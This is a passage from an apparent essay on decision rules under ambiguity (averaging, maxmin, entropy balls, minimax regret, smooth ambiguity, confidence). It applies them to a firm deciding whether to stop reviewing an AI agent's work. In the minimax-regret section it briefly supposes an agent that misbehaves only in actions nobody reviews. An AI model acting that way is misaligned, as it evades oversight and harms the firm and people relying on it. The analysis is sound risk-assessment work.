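In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts most of these examples but denies that they are absurd. The sure-thing principle amounts to two requirements: judging a decision only by what can still happen, and carrying out plans made earlier. Anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to relax at least one of them. A gambler who refuses to hear about the yellow ball gives up information to keep to a plan, much as a smoker trying to quit throws away cigarettes. If the gambler could make a binding promise to bet on black, they would have no reason to refuse the news. Siniscalchi agrees, however, that the gambler who pays the fee without foreseeing the switch is irrational.

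A firm can often make a nearly binding promise. Before running a test, it could write down which results would make it restore the reviews, and give someone outside the team the power to enforce this. The information example is then much less of a problem in practice, though it is still odd that the firm needs such an arrangement to protect itself from its own rule.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had said that their critique also covered several newer rules for ambiguity, including one that Mukerji helped to devise. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of their arguments don't apply to those rules. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a middle position. He agrees that a mere taste for avoiding ambiguity is a poor justification for anything, but denies that picking one reasonable-looking probability and acting on it is harmless.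 His example is a version of Pascal's wager with more than 20 rival gods, each of whom rewards only their own followers. With his payoffs, following a god makes sense only if that god has at least a 5% chance of existing. Since the evidence for each is the same and they can't all have a 5% chance, whoever picks one is acting on a hope that the evidence doesn't support.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) give the reply that matters most for the firm in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They point out that beliefs can be consistent and still have nothing to do with the evidence. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless breaks none of Savage's axioms. They also imagine a government deciding whether to go to war over a suspected nuclear programme when its experts disagree. If a probability of 90% would justify war and 20% would not, they think it irrational to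 pick 90% just to have a number. The government could instead keep the status quo unless it has good reason to change it, or plan for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither approach is perfectly rational, and conclude that sometimes no available choice is perfectly rational.

This seems right about the worked case. A firm with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stops the reviews, while a firm with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets an average of 3.34% and keeps them. Both firms obey Savage's axioms, and both can plan consistently and welcome new information. The consistency argument is a good reason to have weights, but it doesn't help a firm choose them, and in this case the choice determines whether the firm keeps the reviews.

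### Averaging models that contradict each other

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) make this complaint about hurricane insurance in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. Modelling companies in that field commonly take a weighted average of their models. But some of the models assume that Atlantic hurricane activity alternates between busy and quiet phases, while others attribute the quiet 1970s and 1980s mainly to volcanic particles that cooled the sea, and so predict no return to those conditions. Averaging the two kinds of model produces a picture of hurricane activity that neither group of scientists believes.

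A Bayesian can answer that the firm's average of 1.36% is a betting rate for someone who doesn't know which model is true, and was never meant to describe the world. It isn't the failure rate under any of the firm's models, but it is a reasonable rate to bet at if the weights on those models are reasonable.

Roussos and colleagues doubt that the weights make sense. Modellers usually set them by scoring each model against the historical record, and the main database of hurricanes that hit the American Atlantic coast has only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Modellers can also choose from dozens of scoring methods, which can favour different models. The popular Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If Middle were exactly right, its expected yearly score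 would be 0.0099 and Low's would be 0.00998, less than 1% worse, even though Low's probability would be wrong by a factor of ten.

Bayesian model averaging avoids the dispute over scores, because Bayes' rule determines how much weight each model gains or loses. But it doesn't solve the shortage of data, and a record with no $100m failures provides very little information under any score.

Their other objection is that averaging discards the spread between models. A firm that averages would make the same decision this year whether its three models all gave 1.36% or ranged from 0.1% to 10%. The spread would still affect what it did next. After one severe failure, the firm would raise its estimate to 7.6% if its models had differed, but keep it at 1.36% if they had agreed. So anyone who averages should at least keep the separate models on file. An insurer with many policies has a further reason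 to do so, since averaging too early hides the chance that the policies all turn out worse than expected together. Defenders and critics of averaging disagree about whether the spread should also change this year's decision. Roussos and colleagues would trust an average only when the uncertainty is known to be small, data are ample and different scoring methods give similar results, and none of these conditions holds for severe failures by AI agents.

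### When the average has no limit

High accounts for most of the expected loss with a tenth of the weight, and on a longer list, models with little weight could raise the average much more. A firm might give a weight of 1/2 to a model with an expected loss of $2m, 1/4 to one with $4m, 1/8 to one with $8m, and so on without end. Each model adds $1m to the average, so the average is infinite even though every model has a finite expected loss.

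Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ordinary learning from limited data can lead to the same result. Someone who knows the centre and width of a bell curve puts the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the centre at about 1 in 3.5 million. Someone who has to estimate both from ten observations would put it at about 1 in 2,000, because the true curve may be wider than the sample suggests. Averaging over the possible widths produces a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme results falls much more slowly than under any single bell curve. If the harm grows exponentially as results get more extreme, it grows faster than the probability falls, and the expected harm is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected harm remains infinite for any finite number of them.

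The economist William Nordhaus, the main critic of this "dismal theorem", describes it as holding only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and on society's aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). The average also becomes finite if there is any limit to how bad things can get. In the example with the endless list, capping the expected loss under any model at about $1bn gives an average of $11m, and capping it at about $1 trillion gives $21m. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal treatment.

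The basic ideas still hold when a cap on losses makes the average finite. But somebody has to choose the cap, and the average would depend on it much more heavily if the tail were fatter than the one in the example. An insurer can set a cap by writing a maximum payment into the policy, but a regulator deciding whether to permit a release cannot cap the harm itself. The regulator has to estimate how bad the worst outcome could be from the same limited evidence that produced the fat tail.

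## Planning for the worst model on the list

A firm that distrusts its weights can instead use the worst-case rule, which picks the option whose worst result under any model is best. In the worked case, the worst result is a $7m loss from stopping the reviews and zero from keeping them, so the firm keeps them. Of the models' expected losses, only High's $10m affects the result.

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended this approach in 1950 for problems where nobody knows the right prior weights. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which came out as a journal article in 1989, derived it from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had done for averaging. Their rule gives an option *f* the value

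$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \; E_P[u(f)]$$

where *C* is the ambiguity set, *u* measures how good each outcome is, and *E*ₚ is the average under model *P*. The name "maxmin" comes from taking the minimum over models and then the maximum over options. If *C* contains only one model, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

### A preference for hedging

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms differ from those of expected utility mainly in how they treat mixtures. Under expected utility, someone who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third option to the same mixture of *g* with that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's value doesn't depend on how the uncertainty turns out. They also add an axiom called uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

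Splitting work between agents can hedge against uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose a firm can use either of two agents, A and B, and has two models of how they fail. Under the first model, A has an expected loss of $1m and B has one of $9m. Under the second, the figures are reversed. Either agent alone has a worst-case expected loss of $9m, but if the firm gives half the work to each, its expected loss is $5m under both models. The worst-case rule therefore favours the split. Someone who averages the models with equal weights gets $5m for A, for B and for the split, and so sees no benefit in hedging. Hansen and Sargent give a similar two-model example in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. They treat the choice of model as unknown, so their set *C* contains possible weights on the models.

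The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if they followed the formula with some set *C*, and that anyone who follows the formula satisfies the axioms. But the set comes from the person's own choices, and no axiom determines which models should be in it. A firm can satisfy every axiom whether or not its list includes High. Savage's axioms likewise don't determine the weights.

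Which model is worst also depends on which side of a contract someone takes. An insurer that follows the rule would want at least $10m to cover the firm's loss, because High is the worst model for whoever has to pay. If the insurer were instead buying a contract that paid it $100m after a severe failure, Low would be the worst model, and it would offer at most $0.1m. At prices between $0.1m and $10m, it would neither sell the cover nor buy the contract. The firm saves only $3m by stopping the reviews, so it would never pay $10m for cover. The rule is therefore a poor way to set a price that people will accept. It is better suited to setting bounds, and researchers have tested worst-case limits on AI agents.

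### Mixing in the best case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that also counts the best model. In its modern form, the alpha-maxmin rule, an option's value is

$$V_\alpha(f) = \alpha \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] + (1-\alpha) \max_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

A firm with an alpha of 1 follows the worst-case rule, and one with an alpha of 0 judges each option by its most favourable model. Stopping the reviews loses $7m under High and gains $2.9m under Low, so its value in millions of dollars is −7α + 2.9(1 − α), which is zero when alpha is about 0.29. Any firm with a higher alpha keeps the reviews, including some that put more weight on the best case than the worst.

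Researchers have also applied this rule to insurers' capital. The rule's weakness is that alpha describes an attitude, so no evidence about agents can show that 0.2 is a better choice than 0.4. The rule also makes no use of Middle. If new tests raised Middle's probability from 1% to 5%, stopping the reviews would lose money under two of the three models, but its alpha-maxmin value would not change.

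### A ball around the weights

Another compromise keeps the weights but allows for their being somewhat wrong. The firm starts with its reference weights and considers every other set of weights that is close enough to them. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy:

$$D(q \,\|\, w) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{w_k}$$

Here *w* is the reference set of weights and *q* is the alternative set. The result is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. All the sets of weights within a chosen distance of *w* form a ball with that distance as its radius.

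The firm then looks for the weights in the ball that give the highest expected loss. If model *k* has an expected loss of *L*ₖ, these weights have the form

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,e^{L_k/\theta}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{L_i/\theta}}$$

where θ is whatever number puts the weights on the edge of the ball. For a radius of 0.37 nats, θ is $5m. The formula multiplies High's weight by e², or about 7.4, Middle's by 1.22 and Low's by 1.02, and then rescales them to add up to 1. High's weight rises from 10% to 43%.

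| Radius (nats) | Low | Middle | High | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | $1.36m |
| 0.12 | 47% | 26% | 27% | $3.04m |
| 0.37 | 36% | 21% | 43% | $4.55m |
| 2.30 | 0% | 0% | 100% | $10m |

A radius of zero gives model averaging, and a radius of 2.30 gives the full worst-case rule. The firm switches from stopping the reviews to keeping them when the radius reaches just under 0.12.

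Equal weights on the three models are 0.24 nats from the reference weights, which is twice 0.12. A firm that could not say why equal weights would be wrong should therefore use a radius of at least 0.24, and would keep the reviews. Updating after one severe failure moves the weights much further, by 1.28 nats, and raises High's weight to 74%.

With enough data, the radius can come from statistics. Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, drew a ball around a model of US share returns and matched its radius to the 95% confidence interval for the average return, using a century of data. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 1 who planned for the worst model in that ball would still hold shares, but would act like someone who trusted the model completely and had a risk aversion of about 1.8. If shares had performed the same but the data covered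 less than about 19 years, the investor would hold none. Aboussalah shows that the investor gives up shares once the ball includes a model under which no risky holding is expected to beat a safe one. The firm switches at 0.12 for the same reason. But the firm has far less than a century of data on $100m failures, so it would have to choose its radius by judgement.

### Robust control

Engineers have long designed controllers that still work when the equations describing a machine are slightly wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach, known as robust control, into economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a game in which the decision maker picks a plan and an imaginary opponent distorts the model to do as much damage as possible, within a limit set by relative entropy.

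Operations researchers call the same calculation distributionally robust optimisation. They choose the action with the best worst-case average over a set of probability distributions. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, recommends it for decision makers with limited data, who can use all the distributions that the data leave plausible.

The same radius can be moderate for a ball around the model weights but extreme for one around the failure probability. A ball around the weights can never produce a failure probability above High's 10%, because it only reweights models on the list. But suppose the firm fears that all its models are wrong, and draws a ball of the same radius, 0.37 nats, around the average failure probability of 1.36%. That ball includes probabilities up to 20%, twice High's figure, and the worst expected loss is $20m.

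Some versions of robust control replace the limit with a penalty. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, let the decision maker consider distant alternatives but penalise each in proportion to its relative entropy. With a penalty of $5m per nat, the firm would get the same worst weights as with the 0.37 limit. Subtracting the $1.85m penalty from the expected loss of $4.55m would leave $2.70m, which is less than the $3m saving, so the firm would stop the reviews. The penalty makes more distant weights count for less, even inside the ball, where the limit would count them fully. A firm should know which version its analysts used before relying on the answer.

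### Minimising regret

Savage suggested a different way to plan without weights, the minimax regret rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from their own. An option's regret under a model is the difference between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded under that model. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

If the firm must review everything or nothing, keeping the reviews risks a regret of $2.9m, the gain it would miss if Low were right. Stopping them risks $7m, so the firm keeps them. If the firm can instead release a share *s* of the agent's work from review, and both the saving and the expected loss are proportional to *s*, its regret in millions of dollars is 2.9(1 − *s*) under Low and 7*s* under High. Its maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, at *s* = 2.9/9.9, or about 29%.

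| Model | Regret if it keeps all reviews | Regret if it stops all reviews | Regret if it releases 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2.9m | $0 | $2.05m |
| Middle | $2m | $0 | $1.41m |
| High | $0 | $7m | $2.05m |

The worst-case rule would release nothing and averaging would release everything, so minimax regret gives the only partial release of the three. (The 29% matches the alpha at which the earlier decision flipped because both calculations balance a gain of $2.9m against a loss of $7m.)

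The answer depends heavily on the assumption that losses are proportional to the share released. An agent that could tell which actions nobody would review might misbehave only in those. In the extreme case, the firm would bear High's full expected loss of $10m to save about $0.9m. A partial release is much safer if the firm picks tasks in which the agent cannot reach anything valuable.

Under minimax regret, an option the firm rejects can also change its choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes letting the agent handle payments without review as well, which would save $12m but raise the cost of a severe failure to $400m. This option would gain $11.6m under Low, so the largest regret from keeping the reviews is now $11.6m. The largest regret is $8.7m for stopping them as originally planned and $28m for the new option. Choosing among the three, the firm rejects the new proposal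 but stops the reviews, which it would have kept without the proposal. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because an option's worst result doesn't depend on what else is available.

### Whether anyone believes the worst case

The most common objection to the worst-case rule is that one extreme model determines the result. A fourth model with a 50% chance of failure would do this even if hardly anybody took it seriously. The rule also gives the same result whether High's weight is 10% or 0.1%.

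The statistician I. J. Good proposed a test for this in 1952, which Hansen and Sargent adopt. Under fairly general conditions, the plan chosen by the worst-case rule is also the best plan for somebody who averages using a particular set of weights, called the least favourable ones. Good thought the plan reasonable only if those weights were reasonable too. In the worked case, keeping the reviews is best for anyone who averages and gives High a weight of about 27% or more. The firm can therefore justify keeping them without being certain of High, as long as an informed person might give it 27%. If High depended on a single discredited test, an informed person would not, and the worst-case rule would be misleading. After the incidents of 2026, 27% seems defensible.

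A ball addresses the complaint about weights more directly, because a model that almost nobody believes can still influence the decision but no longer settles it. If High's reference weight were only 0.1%, with the rest divided between Low and Middle in the same proportions as before, a radius of 0.37 nats would raise it to about 10%. The worst expected loss would then be roughly $1.4m, and the firm would stop the reviews.

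### When news arrives

Another objection is that someone who plans with the worst-case rule may abandon the plan when new information arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's gambler, for example, planned to bet on black but switched to red after learning that the ball was not yellow. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) works through a version of this problem and offers a remedy.

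Their urn still has 90 balls, 30 of them red, but the gambler believes that between 15 and 45 are black and the rest are yellow. The same reversal happens because a different model is worst at each stage. At the start, the gambler fears there are 45 black balls, but after the news, the gambler fears there are only 15.

Epstein and Schneider prove that, given their other axioms, plans stay consistent only if the ambiguity set is "rectangular" and the decision maker updates each model in it by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it includes every combination of a belief about the next piece of news and a belief about what follows it. With two possible pieces of news, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write such a set as

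$$C = \{\,a\,\mu_1 + (1-a)\,\mu_2 \;:\; a \in [\underline{a}, \overline{a}],\ \mu_1 \in C_1,\ \mu_2 \in C_2\,\}$$

where *a* is the probability of the first piece of news, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ contain the beliefs that the person might hold after each one. Any set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations.

In the urn, the chance of yellow could be as low as one sixth, and the chance of red if the ball is not yellow could be as high as two thirds. Combining these gives red a probability of 5/9, or 56%, and other combinations put it as low as 20%, even though the gambler knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Including these impossible models lowers the worst-case chance of black or yellow from 67% to 44%, so the gambler prefers red or yellow from the beginning. The plan is now consistent, but only because the gambler no longer starts out preferring black or yellow,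 which is the choice the theory was meant to explain.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the enlargement as adding new experts to a panel. Suppose one real expert thinks an agent has a 50% chance of failing a planned test and, if it passes, a 1% chance of a severe failure. Another puts these chances at 10% and 8%. The rectangular set also includes an imaginary expert who says 50% and 8%, a combination that no real expert believes.

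Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of models used to make decisions need not match the set somebody thinks possible. This is coherent, but Hansen and Sargent point out that the worst case may then fail Good's test because it is a model the decision maker does not believe. The problem is much worse for someone who fears that every model is wrong and surrounds each with a relative-entropy ball. Making that set rectangular adds so many models that Hansen and Sargent consider the resulting decisions implausibly cautious. A rectangular set also depends on the order in which news arrives, so one built for learning whether the ball is yellow may not work for learning whether it is red.

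Hansen and Sargent note that a set is rectangular without any additions if it includes every possible weighting of the models. A firm that used such a set with Low, Middle and High would never contradict its own plans, but it would never learn anything, because a weight of 100% on High would stay at 100% after any number of good years. If the firm instead updated each set of weights in the 0.37 ball, the worst expected loss would fall below $3m after eight failure-free years of comparable unreviewed agents elsewhere. That seems a more sensible response to evidence, even though a ball is not generally rectangular. A firm that commits in advance to how it will respond to each test result has little need for the imaginary experts.

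Rectangular sets do make it easier to compute a worst-case plan with many steps. The standard method, dynamic programming, starts from the last decision and works backwards. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision maker who is unsure how likely each action is to lead to each result. It proves that, under fairly broad conditions, the method works with only three ways of combining the possibilities: the worst case, the best case and the plain average. Averaging becomes computationally hard if the same unknown model applies at every step, whereas the worst case over a suitable rectangular set can be computed efficiently. Someone planning thousands of steps may therefore use the worst-case rule because it is the cautious rule that a computer can handle.

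### Leaving out the least credible models

For a single decision, there is a close link between worst cases and quantiles. Suppose a decision maker is willing to accept a 5% chance of doing worse than some guaranteed level, and wants that level to be as high as possible. This means choosing the action with the best 5% quantile. Simeone proves that the decision maker can get the same answer by choosing a prediction set, which is a list of possibilities that contains the truth with a probability of at least 95%, and planning for the worst possibility on it. The set has to be chosen well. For an action *a* and a tolerance α (no relation to the alpha in the alpha-maxmin rule),

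$$Q_\alpha(a) = \max_{S:\,P(S)\ge 1-\alpha}\ \min_{s \in S}\ u(s,a)$$

where *Q* is the quantile and *S* is the prediction set.

The proof starts with the set of all possibilities in which the action does at least as well as its quantile. By the definition of a quantile, this set has enough probability to be allowed, and its worst result is no lower than the quantile. No other allowed set can have a better worst result, because the action would then do better than its quantile with at least the required probability, which contradicts the definition.

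If the firm trusts the weights on its three models, it can use those models as the possibilities. With a tolerance of 10%, it can leave High out, since Low and Middle together have a weight of 90%. The worst remaining model is Middle, under which stopping the reviews gains $2m, so the firm stops them. With a tolerance of 5%, it has to include High and keeps the reviews. The tolerance lets the firm leave out a model with very little weight, so adding one to the list need not change the worst-case decision.

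The weights may be unavailable, but a set of outcomes can still come with a guarantee that it contains the truth often enough on average. A technique called conformal prediction can build such sets from past cases without a model of how those cases arose. If the decision maker knows only this guarantee, planning for the worst outcome in the set is the best cautious policy for any tolerance up to one half, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proved an earlier version of the result for these sets. Rare failures require a lot of data, because with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the standard method needs about 1,000 comparable past cases before it can rule anything out.

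A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the excluded possibilities are. With a tolerance of 10%, the firm would stop the reviews whether a severe failure under High cost $100m or $100bn. That may be acceptable for a company whose losses are limited by bankruptcy, but a regulator has to consider the people who would bear the remaining losses.

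## Giving bad models extra weight

A firm may want High to count for more than its 10% weight without letting it settle the decision alone. The smooth ambiguity rule keeps every model and every weight, but puts each model's verdict through a curve that makes bad verdicts count for more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which appeared as a journal article in 2005, proposed it. For a finite list of models, the rule gives an option *f* the value

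$$V(f) = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi\big(E_k[u(f)]\big)$$

As in the worst-case rule, *E*ₖ[*u*(*f*)] is the option's average value under model *k*. The function φ transforms each of these values, and the rule averages the results using the weights *w*ₖ. If φ is a straight line, the rule is model averaging. If φ flattens as values rise, a value $1m below the average lowers the option's overall value by more than a value $1m above the average raises it. The firm then dislikes options whose merit depends on which model is right.

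Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone whose best guess is that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. That guess rests on much less evidence than a 20% chance in a lottery with published odds, so the person may want to treat it with more caution. The rule follows from three assumptions. People use expected utility for lotteries with known odds. They also use it for bets on which model is right, though they may be more averse to risk there. And they value any other option as they would a bet that pays, under each model, what the option would be worth if that model were true. The bend in φ measures how much more averse to risk they are when betting on models than when playing lotteries.

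The smooth rule separates what a firm believes about the models, which the weights express, from how much it dislikes not knowing which model is right, which φ expresses. The worst-case rule mixes the two. A firm that plans with a larger ambiguity set than another may know less about agents or may just be more cautious, and you can't tell which from the set. Under the smooth rule, two firms can agree on every weight and still decide differently because their φ differs. New test results should change their weights but not φ.

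### The exponential version

The most convenient curve is φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*tx*), where *t* measures aversion to ambiguity. With this curve, adding the same sure amount to every option never changes the choice. If the firm values money at face value, the rule turns the models' expected losses *L*ₖ into one equivalent loss:

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln \sum_k w_k\,e^{tL_k}$$

In the worked case, with losses in millions of dollars and *t* = 0.2, the sum is 0.6*e*^0.02 + 0.3*e*^0.2 + 0.1*e*^2, or about 1.717. Its logarithm is 0.541, and dividing by 0.2 gives $2.70m. That is below the $3m saving, so the firm stops the reviews.

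An entropy penalty of $5m per nat also gave $2.70m for the same three models. The two calculations always agree, because

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln \sum_k w_k e^{tL_k} \;=\; \max_q \left[\sum_k q_k L_k - \frac{1}{t}\,D(q\,\|\,w)\right]$$

To prove this, write *Z* for the sum on the left and let *q*\* be the weights *w*ₖ*e*^(*tL*ₖ)/*Z*. Putting *q*\* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any weights *q*,

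$$D(q\,\|\,q^*) = D(q\,\|\,w) - t\sum_k q_k L_k + \ln Z$$

and rearranging gives

$$\sum_k q_k L_k - \frac{1}{t}D(q\,\|\,w) = \frac{1}{t}\ln Z - \frac{1}{t}D(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of weights are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when *q* = *q*\*, where it equals (1/*t*) ln *Z*.

So 1/*t* sets the penalty for moving the weights. As *t* approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the weights stay where they are and the result is model averaging. As *t* grows without limit, the penalty approaches zero and all the weight goes to the worst model.

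| *t* (per $1m) | Weight on High in *q*\* | Equivalent loss | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1.36m | Stop |
| 0.1 | 22% | $1.90m | Stop |
| 0.2 | 43% | $2.70m | Stop |
| 0.23 | 50% | $3.0m | About even |
| 0.5 | 93% | $5.54m | Keep |
| No limit | 100% | $10m | Keep |

The firm switches when High's shifted weight reaches about 50%. This threshold is higher than the 27% under plain averaging because the penalty cancels part of the extra loss.

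The identity gives the exponential rule two justifications. A firm can use it because it dislikes ambiguity, or because it is neutral about ambiguity but doubts its own weights and wants a plan that still works if they are moderately wrong. The firms' choices wouldn't show which reason applies. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues point out the same two interpretations for a more general version of the rule. The identity depends on the exponential curve, since other curves don't correspond to a relative-entropy penalty.

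Because *t* is measured per $1m, the rule gives bad models more weight as the sums grow. An insurer with *t* = 0.1 would treat one firm's risk as a loss of $1.90m. If it covered ten such firms and the same model were true of all their agents, its expected loss under every model would be ten times as large. The formula would then give $77m, or $7.70m per firm.

### Epstein's urns

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, objected to the assumption that people use expected utility when they bet on which model is right. One of his thought experiments has two urns. The label urn holds three balls, one marked *r* and two marked *b* or *g* in an unknown mix. Somebody draws a label, which determines the three balls that go in the colour urn. If the label is *r*, they are one red, one blue and one green; if it is *b*, one red and two blue; and if it is *g*, one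 red and two green. People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball drawn from the colour urn.

Both bets resemble Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, so someone averse to ambiguity might well make Ellsberg's choices in both. But a bet on the label is a bet on which composition of the colour urn is right, and the smooth rule requires expected utility for such bets, which excludes Ellsberg's choices. Epstein thinks that if behaviour differs between the two bets, Ellsberg's choices should be more likely in the bet on the label, because people know less about the labels. The chance of drawing *b* could be zero, while the chance of drawing blue is at least one ninth.

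A variation tests whether beliefs can be separated from attitude. The label urn now has 90 balls, 30 of them marked *r*. In one version, people know nothing about how the other 60 divide between *b* and *g*. In another, they know that there are at least 20 of each, which should make a bet on blue more attractive because less is unknown. By symmetry, however, the weights on the three compositions are one third each in both versions. So φ must differ between the versions, even though it is supposed to describe the person and not the urn. Epstein concludes that φ measured with urns can't be used to study financial markets.

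Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's list of models left out the main unknown, which is how many balls carry each label, and that each possible mix of labels should be a model. In their version, the label urn has six balls, two marked *r* and the other four marked *b* or *g*, so there are five possible mixes. The chance of blue is 5/9, 4/9, 1/3, 2/9 or 1/9, depending on the mix. With weights on these five models, the rule produces Ellsberg's choices for both labels and colours, and the preference is stronger for labels, as Epstein wanted. Learning that there is at least one *b* and one *g* rules out the two extreme mixes. This changes the weights but not φ, and makes the bet on blue more attractive.

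Epstein had anticipated this move and objected that if the label urn exists only in someone's head, enlarging the list can explain away any behaviour. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that a physical label urn makes the assumption testable, and that the list should always be detailed enough to express whatever information people have.

The reply resolves the paradox for the rule, but it leaves the analyst with a difficult choice about which unknowns to treat as ambiguity and which as ordinary chance. Suppose Low, Middle and High describe three kinds of agent that a vendor ships at random. The firm knows that Low agents are twice as common as Middle ones. It doesn't know whether High agents make up none of the shipments or 20% of them, and thinks these equally likely. Its agent still has a 10% chance of being High and an average expected loss of $1.36m. But there are now only two models,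 with expected losses of $0.4m and $2.32m, and at *t* = 0.2 the equivalent loss is $1.45m instead of $2.70m. Even the worse model's expected loss is below $3m, so the firm wouldn't keep the reviews at any value of *t*. The list of models may therefore matter more than *t*, which is a reason for an insurer to agree on the list before arguing about *t*.

In Epstein's other thought experiment, two people who have never communicated each fill an urn with 50 balls, each red or blue. Epstein thought that half a bet on red from each urn should be no better than a whole bet on red from one urn, because neither bet hedges the other. Someone averse to ambiguity should also prefer a known 50% chance of winning to a combination of bets that leaves the chance unclear. He proved that the smooth rule cannot produce both attitudes, but the worst-case rule can.

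Klibanoff and colleagues countered that the half-bets are better. Splitting the bet halves the exposure to each urn, and the two urns are unlikely to be bad together. The same applies to a firm that splits work between two vendors. Suppose each vendor's agent independently has an equal chance of an expected loss of $1m or $9m for the whole job. Using one vendor has an equivalent loss of $6.45m at *t* = 0.2, while splitting the work evenly lowers it to $5.78m. Under the worst-case rule, splitting has no benefit, since both agents could be bad and the worst case is $9m either way. The rule favoured a split in the earlier example because each agent was good exactly when the other was bad. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an early experiment, by a team that included Mukerji, in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the split.

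The smooth rule seems more sensible on this point. But the benefit depends on the vendors being independent, and it disappears if both built their agents on the same AI system.

### Measuring people's aversion

Two studies estimated how much people dislike ambiguity, and both found large differences between people. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) asked people to divide money among three assets, each of which paid in a different state of the world. Only one state had a known probability. For most people, the researchers could not reject ordinary expected utility. In *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) used the smooth rule to calculate how much people would give up to avoid ambiguity. They found that the average response to ambiguity was about as strong as the response to ordinary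 risk.

Even an exact estimate would be hard to use at a different scale. Suppose someone faces a €1,000 loss with a probability that is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and treats it like a known 16%, roughly as the Rotterdam students of Baillon and colleagues treated an imprecise 10%. With the exponential curve, this person's *t* is about 16,000 per €1m. Using that *t* in the worked case would give a firm an equivalent loss within a few hundred dollars of the full $10m. If the firm instead scaled *t* to the gap between the best and worst expected losses, *t* would be about 0.33 and the equivalent loss about $4.0m. Epstein reports that economists who applied laboratory estimates to finance used a power curve, which avoids the absurd result by making aversion proportional. That convention is reasonable, but it does not come from the laboratory data.

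A regulator has some reason to care about these estimates, because it acts for the public and a dislike of ambiguity is among people's preferences. But the estimates vary too much to establish a single public preference. They also describe how people handle modest sums of their own money, not how they would want an official to handle a danger to their neighbours. And if the dislike is only a habit, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein think, it may be a poor guide to policy.

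The identity suggests that a public body would do better to choose *t* by looking at the weights it implies. A regulator that adopts *t* = 0.2 in the worked case is acting as if High had a 43% weight, with a penalty subtracted for departing from its best estimate. Critics can use evidence about agents to dispute that weight, which they could not do if *t* were simply a matter of taste.

### Letting the stakes choose the models

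Ellsberg's imagined respondent was willing to use a rough estimate for bets in pennies but not for serious ones. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, based a rule on this attitude. In Hill's example, a regional governor has to decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage crops. Experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 seems representative, and the governor approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is as likely to reach other farms as the fumes were, but the governor now hesitates because the benefits and the harm are both 1,000 times larger.

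If the governor values money in proportion to its amount, neither averaging nor the worst-case rule with a fixed ambiguity set can explain this, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 never changes which option either rule selects. Hill's explanation is that the governor has the same beliefs in both cases but needs more confidence to act on them when more is at stake.

The confidence rule uses a series of ambiguity sets, each containing the one before. A claim that is true under every model in a large set deserves more confidence than one that is true only in a small set. The value of an option is

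$$V(f) = \min_{P \in D(\sigma(f))} E_P[u(f)]$$

where σ(*f*) is the stakes, which Hill measures by the option's worst possible outcome, and *D* picks the set to use at those stakes. Otherwise this is the worst-case rule.

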